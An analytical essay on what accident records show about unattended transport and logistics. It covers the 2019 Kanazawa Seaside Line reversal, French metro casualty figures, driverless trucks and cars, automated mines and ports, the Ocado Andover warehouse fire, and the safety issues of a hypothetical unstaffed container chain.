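The best-documented failure of an unattended train happened in Yokohama on 1 June 2019. A five-car train with 25 passengers was due to leave Shin-Sugita, a terminus on the Kanazawa Seaside Line, at 8:15 p.m. It left on time in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at about 25 km/h, injuring 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident back to the factory:

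1. Workers had installed a bundle of cables so that it touched a steel part of the train's frame, without enough protection. Years of vibration wore through the insulation on the wire that told the motors to run outbound.
2. The wire broke during an outbound trip about an hour before the accident. When the motor controller received no direction, it kept the last one it had, so the train carried on outbound and nobody noticed. It then came back inbound normally, because a separate wire gave that command.
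3. At Shin-Sugita, the ground equipment told the train to go outbound. The command never reached the motors, whose controller still remembered "inbound".
4. The train reported that it was set to go outbound. It based this on a different wire, which selected the driving desk at the outbound end and was working.
5. The ground equipment sent the command to depart. Nothing on the train or the ground detected that it was moving backwards, and the brakes acted only after it had hit the buffers.

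The movement took eight seconds. The controllers received no alarm beforehand and learned of the accident from an emergency-brake alert, a passenger's call and the station staff.

Britain's Office of Rail and Road wants positive confirmation before an unattended train moves. The Yokohama train sent a confirmation, but it covered which driving desk was active, not which way the motors would turn. Designers therefore have to check that a confirmation measures the dangerous condition itself.

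The memory function came from ordinary trains, where a driver would notice the reversal and stop. The board found that the railway, the train manufacturer and the equipment supplier hadn't properly agreed on what each device should do, and that it was unclear who was responsible for making the whole system work together. They hadn't thought enough about what changes when no driver is aboard.

The board also notes that no unattended train was known to have run backwards before. The line had run without drivers since 1994, but this type of train entered service only in 2011, so much of that clean record came from other trains. Insulation wear also would not appear in an incident record until it caused a failure.

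Intelligent Transport's *Championing the case for automated metros*, an undated industry article, claims that unattended metros have had only one serious operational accident, in Osaka, "platform and track incidents aside". That is not true today, because there has also been an accident at Kanazawa. The Kelana Jaya collision is another counterexample if one counts a train that a person was driving during a recovery. Leaving out platform and track incidents matters even more, because deaths on metros happen at the platform edge.

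France publishes the most useful figures. In *Rapport annuel 2024*, Fasquel (2025) counts 582 people injured or killed in 2024, over about 2.6 billion trips on French metros and the parts of the Paris suburban railway that STRMTG supervises. Four of them died, all at the platform edge or on the track beside it. These figures exclude suicides, attempted suicides and workplace accidents.

Fasquel doesn't give passenger-kilometres, but if the average trip were 5 km, the total would be about 13 billion, with 45 casualties and 0.3 deaths per billion. These rough rates combine driven and unattended lines because the report doesn't separate casualties by level of automation. Unattended lines carried 43% of metro trips.

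Trains on these networks collided with each other six times from 2015 to 2024, in about 970 million train-kilometres. None of those collisions happened in 2024, when the unattended lines ran about 49 million train-kilometres. By the rule of three, that year alone shows only that unattended trains collide less than once in 16 million train-kilometres, an upper limit ten times the average rate for all the lines over the decade.

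Platform doors explain part of any safety advantage that unattended lines have. Operators recorded 4,280 deliberate intrusions onto the track on lines without doors and 79 on lines with them. Most unattended lines have doors, so a simple comparison with driven lines would attribute the doors' effect to automation. Falls inside trains, excluding those during boarding and alighting, caused about 42% of all casualties, and automation can reduce or increase such falls. Passengers fell less often on unattended rubber-tyred metros than on driven ones, but newly installed control systems caused extra emergency braking in 2024 while engineers fixed the faults.

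An injury count can also miss a serious problem. In Rennes, a fault closed line b, an unattended metro, in November 2023. The line reopened in December, but a second failure, this time involving the guidance system, closed it again in January for more than five months. Neither failure injured anyone, so neither adds to the injury count.

### Driverless trucks and cars

Driverless trucks have covered too few miles to show how their crash rate compares with that of ordinary trucks. Early in 2026 Aurora was reporting about 250,000 driverless miles, most of them with an observer aboard, and no collision that it attributed to its system. American police record roughly 1.5 crashes involving large trucks per million truck miles. At that rate, an ordinary fleet would average about 0.4 crashes over Aurora's distance and would have a 69% chance of having none. The comparison also favors Aurora because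 the police figure includes crashes that other drivers caused.

Evidence on whether driverless trucks have fewer ordinary crashes could come fairly soon. Twenty trucks each driving 200,000 miles would cover 4 million miles a year, and an ordinary fleet would average six police-recorded crashes over that distance. If the driverless trucks had one or none, that would be real evidence that they crash less, provided the comparison used the same motorways. It would still be very weak evidence about deaths.

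Driverless cars have a much longer record. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than estimated for human drivers in the same cities, according to a study by Waymo's own researchers. The insurance study, by researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. Swiss Re's involvement makes that study more credible, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges risk, but nobody without a connection to Waymo controlled either dataset.

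Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, while an automated car's sensors record nearly all of its crashes. A raw comparison would therefore make the automated car look worse than it is, so researchers have to estimate the number of unreported human crashes. Underreporting matters much less for crashes that cause serious injuries, because the police usually attend them.

The car results are good evidence that automated driving can reduce crashes over tens of millions of miles, but poor evidence about any particular truck. Aurora's trucks use different software from Waymo's cars, drive on faster roads and need much longer to stop. A truck that weighs 15 times as much as a robotaxi has about 70 times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as the robotaxi has at 30 mph. The truck also has to be safer than professional drivers on motorways, whereas the robotaxi is compared with the general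 public in city traffic.

### Ports and mines

National statistics combine injuries at automated and manual container terminals, and no public dataset appears to separate them. Separating them by terminal could still mislead. For example, all the deaths at Ports of Auckland during its automation project would be counted as deaths at an automating port, although none involved an automated machine. A useful record would include which machine was involved, whether it was working automatically and what the injured person was doing there.

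Insurers see claims from both automated and conventional terminals. Their figures can show which machines and causes cost the most, and might show whether a terminal's claims for damaged equipment fell after automation. But they can't establish that automated terminals injure fewer people, because a separate workers' compensation scheme often pays for injuries and a port may cover small losses itself. Terminals that automate also tend to be large and well funded, so lower claims might partly reflect better maintenance.

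Autonomous mine trucks are the closest comparison. They are heavy vehicles that run on private land with controlled access, often alongside human-driven vehicles. Incident rates at mines can be calculated per hour worked, but those hours cover everyone on the site, including people who never go near an autonomous truck.

The most quoted figures come from the companies that sell the trucks. Komatsu and Caterpillar both advertise billions of tonnes hauled without any injury that the companies attribute to their systems. Measuring by tonnes makes the safety record look stronger than measuring by distance. If a truck carries 250 tonnes on a round trip of 10 km, a billion tonnes takes 4 million trips, or 40 million km. Even with no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about one per 13 million km.

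"Attributed to the system" can also be interpreted in different ways. In the Western Australian near miss, the haul trucks had worked as designed, and the operators boarding them had misread the trucks' status. If one of the operators had died, a vendor might have attributed the death to a failure to follow procedure, while a mining company deciding whether to buy the trucks would want it counted.

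### When nobody has died

AMSJ wrote of the September 2022 derailment, "Nobody was injured since the heavy vehicle is automated." That explanation is fair. When an ore train ran into stationary wagons at Weipa in Queensland in 2019, the driver's cab separated from the locomotive (ATSB, *Multiple safety actions taken in response to Weipa train collision*, 2023). A train with an empty cab can't injure a driver that way. But running trains without drivers also makes injuries a bad measure of how often they crash, because fewer people are exposed to each crash.

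A record of no injuries can also rest on the company's own account. After the May 2024 collision, MQ World carried Rio Tinto's statement that nobody had been nearby, which the union disputes. French metro operators may undercount deaths unintentionally. They told STRMTG that they struggle to find out what happens to injured people after they leave the network, so a passenger who dies in hospital a week later may still be recorded as injured.

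AutoHaul's four known accidents injured nobody. If each accident had the same chance of injuring someone, that chance could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence, because 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. The accidents also happened in remote parts of the Pilbara, where 38 wagons can derail without hitting anyone. Even a complete record would have to be interpreted with that remoteness in mind.

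## Which precedents apply to unattended logistics

In unattended logistics, machines move, store and hand over freight with no staff on site for hours or days, although people may monitor them remotely. A company planning such a site has no record of its own to show a regulator, so it will probably cite the record of another operation, such as an ore railway, a fenced terminal or a fleet of driverless trucks.

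One current example is Del Papa Distributing's beer warehouse in Texas. Block One Automation (2025), which supplied the robots, announced in December 2025 that the warehouse was running a "fully unmanned third shift". Before they leave, the daytime staff put out fresh stock and load the system's connection points. Overnight, the robots sort and pick products and stack customer orders on pallets. The shift had been running for several weeks, but this account comes from the supplier. Lantech announced in *Joint deployment at Del Papa Distributing closes the loop* that automatic pallet wrapping would follow in summer 2026.

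Many highly automated warehouses still have people in them. KION Group's *Dark, Lights-out, Always-On* distinguishes a "dark" warehouse, where a few people step in for exceptions and maintenance, from a "lights-out" one, which goes further. Suppliers don't use the terms consistently. The "lights-out" nights that the robot maker Brightpick offers still need a few supervisors on site, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). In Torrance, California, 170 robots work around the clock in a warehouse that Maersk runs for Puma. Nearly 100 people also work there, loading clothes into the storage grid and packing orders by hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers* (2026).

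SupplyChainBrain's *The March of Material-Handling Automation* describes a few sites that need no human labour for storing, picking or packing, but even these keep a person at the loading dock. At most sites that run overnight without pickers, people return in the morning to handle the orders the robots have prepared. This makes an unstaffed night much easier than an unstaffed weekend, when a jam on Friday evening could last until Monday.

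### The argument from precedent

A company that cites an earlier operation is relying on an argument like this:

1. The earlier operation ran without operators and caused an acceptable amount of harm.
2. Identifiable features of that operation caused the good result.
3. The new operation has those features.
4. The new operation's additional hazards are bounded, meaning that the company can show a limit to the harm they could do.
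5. Therefore a regulator can approve the new operation on similar grounds.

The first premise is hard to establish when public records are as sparse as AutoHaul's. Companies also tend to cite projects that survived, so an applicant is more likely to mention Rotterdam than Auckland. A precedent can still support a smaller claim. Rotterdam's long experience makes it credible that a terminal can keep people away from its carriers and still move freight, even without figures showing that fewer people are injured there than at a manual terminal.

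The second premise is hard to establish because features are often introduced together, as with platform doors and unattended trains, and it is hard to tell which of them prevented accidents. Some of the result may also be luck. However, engineers can often trace how a feature works, as with a platform door that physically blocks a fall. If nobody can explain how a feature prevented harm, another company doesn't know what to copy.

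An applicant can make the third premise look true by describing both operations vaguely. "Controlled access" could mean a gate that cuts power to the machines or a sign telling people to keep out. According to Tiusanen and colleagues, the key point of ISO 17757 is that safety requirements should take account of conditions and risks at the particular site. This need not rule out borrowing evidence from other sites, even though no two are identical, since a brake that works in one port will usually work in another. A company can compare measured values, such as crossings per kilometre or minutes until help arrives, and provide new evidence wherever the values differ.

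The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because nobody can list hazards they haven't thought of. In February 2019 a fire destroyed the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Andover, in southern England. The local chief fire officer called a fire in an industrial building with this technology "unprecedented within the UK", according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado Andover fire unprecedented within the UK*. Fires in ordinary warehouses were a poor guide, because aisles separate the racking in those buildings, whereas Ocado's robots ran on top of a dense block of stock.

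The best response is to limit the harm, whatever its cause. A fire wall can contain a fire whether it starts in a battery charger or a light fitting. A company can also begin with short unstaffed shifts and little stock. But these measures have to protect people outside the site too. The Andover fire forced nearby residents to leave their homes.

Even if all four premises hold, "similar grounds" means that the regulator asks for the same kinds of evidence, which the applicant still has to supply.

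### What to compare

The cases in earlier sections suggest eight features that affect either how much harm an operation can do or how much outsiders can trust its record.

| Feature | A case where it mattered | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be present | Platform doors keep nearly everyone off metro tracks | People and vehicles that can enter each day |
| One owner of vehicles and site | At Urda, trains from two operators shared a line after its protection failed | Companies that can command a vehicle or change the site |
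| A safe stop | Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over | Places to stop, and how long a vehicle can stay there |
| Energy and cargo hazard | BHP's runaway ore train reached 162 km/h | Weight, speed, battery size and what can burn |
| Fixed routes | Rio Tinto could put scanners at its active crossings | Share of the route the company has surveyed and equipped |
| Time until help arrives | A San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold | The slowest likely arrival at night |
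| An authority that can refuse | ONRSR examined AutoHaul first, while Texas accepts a signed statement | What outsiders examined before the start |
| Public reporting | Most public information on AutoHaul's accidents comes from the news | Whether accidents and distance appear together |

A new railway could share seven features with AutoHaul and still be dangerous if it ran through a town, so the number of shared features is not enough to decide whether the precedent applies.

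The packaging in a warehouse can hold more energy than a moving train, which people tend to overlook because they think of energy in terms of moving vehicles. One of AutoHaul's loaded trains, weighing 35,500 tonnes and travelling at 70 km/h, has about 6.7 billion joules of kinetic energy, while a small warehouse robot has almost none. But cardboard releases roughly 16 million joules per kilogram when it burns, so about 420 kg of it holds as much energy as the train, and a warehouse may hold hundreds of tonnes of packaging. A fire releases its energy much more slowly than a collision, so sprinklers and firefighters have time to act if the fire is detected.

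### One container, four legs

Suppose a company wants to move 20 containers a night from a ship to a warehouse. One holds spare batteries for electric bicycles. An automated carrier takes it from the quay to the stack, a train hauls it 200 km on a private railway, and a truck carries it 8 km on a public road to the warehouse, which has no staff at night. A different company runs each leg.

| Leg | Closest precedent | What carries over | What doesn't | Extra evidence needed |
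|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quay to stack | Fenced terminals in Rotterdam and Los Angeles | Fences, locked gates and fixed routes | Having staff nearby to notice trouble and repair machines | Proof that the yard is empty before the last shift leaves, and fire detection in the stack |
| Private railway | AutoHaul | One company in control, and signalling that can stop a train for a blocked crossing | Cargo that doesn't burn or attract thieves, and a remote route | A study of every crossing, and tests of fire and derailment detection on container wagons |
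| Public road | Aurora's driverless trucks | The structure of the safety case and the backup systems | Evidence from motorway driving | Supervised trips on this road, and a safe place to stop along each part of it |
| Warehouse at night | Del Papa's overnight shift | Robots working while nobody is nearby | Evidence from storing beer | Fire tests with the actual stock, and an automatic call to the fire service |

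The terminal has the best precedent, but operations from "quay to stack" can't be entirely unattended while lashers are working on the ship. After they leave, the yard could run with no staff on site. The last person out would need to check that nobody remains, because a mechanic left behind would be alone with the machines. The terminal could require every personal key to be back in its panel before the unattended shift begins. Warehouse robots would be a poor substitute, since Tiusanen and colleagues note that automation has proved "vastly more demanding" outdoors.

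On the railway, the number of level crossings matters a lot. A 200 km line would have about 12 at AutoHaul's density of one every 16 km, but nearly 180 at the density of Parallel Systems' test section in Georgia. Scanners at 12 crossings might be affordable, but 180 crossings would mean many more chances for a detector or radio link to fail.

Help could also be slow to reach a stopped train. Response crews based at both ends of the line and averaging 80 km/h by road would need 75 minutes to reach the middle. The company should decide in advance where a train with a burning container will stop. The nearest place with road access and water might be better than the spot where the alarm went off.

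The truck's fixed route is an advantage because the developer can examine every junction and test the truck at each one in the dark and in rain. At 20 loaded trips a night, a year of supervised running would provide 7,300 trips. If none had a dangerous fault, the rule of three would put the fault rate below about one in 2,400 trips. That rate would still allow about three dangerous faults a year, so the company would also need good evidence about the truck's design.

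Slowing down would shorten the truck's stopping distance without adding much time to a short journey. At 80 km/h, a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay needs 84 metres to stop. At 50 km/h it needs 38 metres, and the 8 km journey takes less than four minutes longer. The lower speed would be much harder to justify on a 1,000-mile route to Phoenix.

Del Papa's warehouse keeps similar working hours to the last leg but handles different cargo. Beer is mostly water, although its packaging burns. Damaged or faulty lithium-ion batteries can produce their own heat and reignite after firefighters put out the flames. A year without incidents in a beer warehouse would be good evidence that robots can build pallets overnight, but very weak evidence that the building could contain a battery fire.

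### A fire with nobody there

The Andover fire is the best-documented case of what people contribute during a fire in an automated warehouse, and it supports both sides of the argument over removing them. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes two storage grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Robots travelled on top of the grids, which had no access for people, and the building had no high-level openings.

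At 1:41 a.m. an electrical arc started a fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse while a robot was charging. The robot's plastic lid caught light, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019). The air-sampling system should have given an early warning but didn't detect the fire. An engineer saw it at 2:15, and staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire started. It burned for four days, destroyed the building and cost Ocado £100 million.

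A person noticed the fire when the detector had failed, which is a good reason to keep someone on site. But people also delayed the call to the fire service and turned off the sprinklers. If the building had been empty and the flow of water through the sprinklers had automatically alerted the fire service, the alert would have gone out at about 2:26, roughly a quarter of an hour before anyone called, and the sprinklers would have stayed on. The outcome of this fire might therefore have been better with nobody there, though the sprinklers might still have lost control of it. Without an automatic alert, the first call could have come from a passer-by who saw smoke.

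An unstaffed warehouse needs at least two kinds of detector that don't share a weakness, such as air sampling and heat sensors, and either should be able to raise the alarm on its own. Ocado added localised smoke detectors and heat sensors at its other centres. It also removed the plastic lids from its robots, which is probably the most dependable of these changes because it works even if every sensor fails.

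A site could reduce the risk from charger fires by moving charging away from the stock, behind a fire-resistant wall, and cutting the power to any charger that overheats. It could also avoid charging while nobody is there, but robots that work all night may need to recharge. Collisions can also start fires. According to the International Code Council, a later fire at another Ocado site began when three robots collided. It injured nobody but cost the company tens of millions in lost revenue.

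Firefighters then need to get in and work safely. *Top-loading automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)*, from If Insurance, advises planning for both powerful sprinklers and effective intervention by the fire brigade. At Andover, some firefighters said robots kept moving around them, according to a repost of The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse 'hampered' firefighters*. On a staffed site, an engineer can meet the crew, stop the robots and explain what is burning. An unstaffed site needs an isolation switch outside the building, a stock list the crew can reach without the site's own network, and a way for the crew to get through the gate. The company should test all of this with the local fire service at night.

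### Fire rules and empty buildings

In England and Wales, the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 requires whoever is responsible for a workplace to assess its fire risks. It doesn't offer a simple permit for running a warehouse without staff. The Order mainly protects people who are lawfully on the premises or close enough to be in danger. Sending the night shift home therefore removes most of the people the assessment covers, but it may also remove the first person to notice a fire. Before making the change, the company should redo the assessment and check every step that relies on staff.

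Rules for automated storage have sometimes been slow to cover new designs. In 2018 the insurer FM Global warned in *Protect Your Warehouse From Emerging Fire Risks* that NFPA 13, the main American sprinkler standard, did not yet deal with automated warehouses and excluded open-top containers. Later editions may cover both, so a designer should check the edition that applies locally.

Some codes allow performance-based design, in which designers use tests or calculations to show that a building meets the safety objective instead of following a ready-made design. UL Solutions describes a retailer's plan for buildings of more than a million square feet, with plastic totes (storage boxes) stacked up to nearly 85 feet high. The specified protection included several lines of sprinklers inside the racks at each maintenance level. A performance-based design resembles a safety case and has the same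 main weakness, which is that it is valid only while its assumptions are true. For example, if the designers assume that a guard will call the fire service within two minutes, the calculation is no longer valid once the site has no guard.

Australia's automated car parks are a useful comparison because machines store the vehicles in spaces that people don't normally enter. Fire Rescue Victoria's *Buildings Incorporating Automated Vehicle Parking Systems* (2020) identifies limits in the building code's standard solution and directs designers to a clause on special hazards. A fire service could issue similar guidance for unstaffed warehouses, covering the storage machinery and how firefighters will operate with no staff there to meet them.

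Insurers may have more influence than the law here, because they can refuse to cover a building or demand extra protection. But an insurer mainly wants to avoid a large claim, and may care less than the neighbours do about an evacuation or a cloud of smoke.

### Theft

AutoHaul offers almost no evidence about theft because it carries iron ore, which is worth little by the truckload and is awkward to steal. Thieves would find a container of electric bicycle batteries much more attractive.

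Theft is also a safety problem, because thieves enter areas that are assumed to be empty in the safety case. A thief who cuts the fence bypasses the gate and the personal keys that protect a mechanic. The Office of Rail and Road wants unattended railways to prevent unauthorised access and to alert controllers whenever someone uses a formal entrance. Those alerts wouldn't detect someone who came through or over the fence, so an unstaffed yard also needs sensors along its boundary.

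The machines should stop when those sensors detect an intruder, but false alarms would stop them too. Ten false alarms in an eight-hour night shift, each stopping work for ten minutes, would take up about a fifth of the shift, and remote staff would be tempted to ignore the next alarm. Smaller zones would help here too, because only the machines near the alarm would have to stop.

On a public road, anyone can stop a driverless truck by standing in front of it. The truck must still stop, because it can't tell a thief from someone who needs help. The company can lock and track the container, and schedule trips so the truck doesn't have to queue outside the warehouse. The company also has to decide what remote staff should do when someone climbs onto the truck, since driving away might protect the cargo but kill the person.

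### Dangerous goods

Transport rules often rely on a crew to deal with dangerous goods. In Europe, ADR, the international agreement on carrying them by road, requires many drivers to have special training and the crew to carry written emergency instructions. Even if the truck's driving system were approved, a company sending the batteries by driverless truck would have to work out how to meet these duties or obtain an exemption, as Aurora had to for its warning triangles.

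The simplest precaution is to exclude declared dangerous goods from unattended journeys at first. But some senders misdescribe their cargo, by mistake or to avoid a surcharge. The company handles 20 containers a night, or 7,300 a year. If one in 1,000 contained undeclared dangerous goods, about seven a year would get through. Every leg of the journey therefore needs fire detection and an emergency plan that doesn't rely entirely on the cargo records.

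Those records also have to travel with the container and reach the warehouse before it assigns a storage place. If the terminal corrects a declaration after the train has left, the correction must reach the railway, the trucking company and the warehouse. Otherwise the system could put the batteries beside cardboard or a robot charger.

### Handovers between companies

The container is transferred three times after it reaches the stack: onto the train, onto the truck and into the warehouse. These transfers are among the hardest physical tasks to automate. Warehouse Automation's *Why UPS Just Bought Hundreds of Truck-Unloading Robots* describes truck unloading as overwhelmingly manual, because boxes differ in size and stability and shift as a machine removes them. CCJ's *Warp cuts costs, boosts efficiency with robotic cross-dock* reports that even at a freight company's nearly fully robotic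 transfer centre, someone has to step in when a pallet arrives damaged or misshapen. The warehouse in this example could leave the container sealed at the dock until morning if it had enough space to do so safely.

The warehouse's and the trucking company's safety cases can each be sound and still leave a hazard where the two operations meet. Suppose a robotic forklift enters a truck's trailer. The warehouse's safety case relies on the truck staying still, and the trucking company's relies on the warehouse reporting when the forklift has left. If that report arrives early, the truck could drive off with the forklift half inside. At some staffed docks, the driver gives up the keys during unloading. An unattended dock could similarly use a device that physically locks the truck in place and releases it only after a separate sensor confirms that no machines are in the trailer.

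The Office of Rail and Road expects railways to use suitable equipment, operating rules and track layout to manage trains moving between areas with different grades of automation. The same approach would help at a boundary between companies, but the companies would first have to agree who controls the vehicle at every moment. They should also agree which company is responsible for each shared hazard, to avoid the kind of confusion behind the Kanazawa accident.

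Faults can also cause delays further back along the journey. Moving 20 containers a night involves 60 handovers, or 21,900 a year. If one in 1,000 went wrong, there would be about 22 failures a year, with nobody at the dock to fix them. With a truck arriving every 24 minutes, a dock that jammed at 11 p.m. would have 20 trucks waiting by 7 a.m., many of them on the public road.

To prevent this, the warehouse should confirm that it has a free dock before each truck leaves the rail terminal, and the rail terminal should confirm that it has space before the train departs. If a confirmation doesn't arrive, the container stays where it is, preferably in a fenced area with fire detection. Someone must also have the authority to halt all four legs at once, even though the companies have different contracts and may lose money whenever the freight stops.
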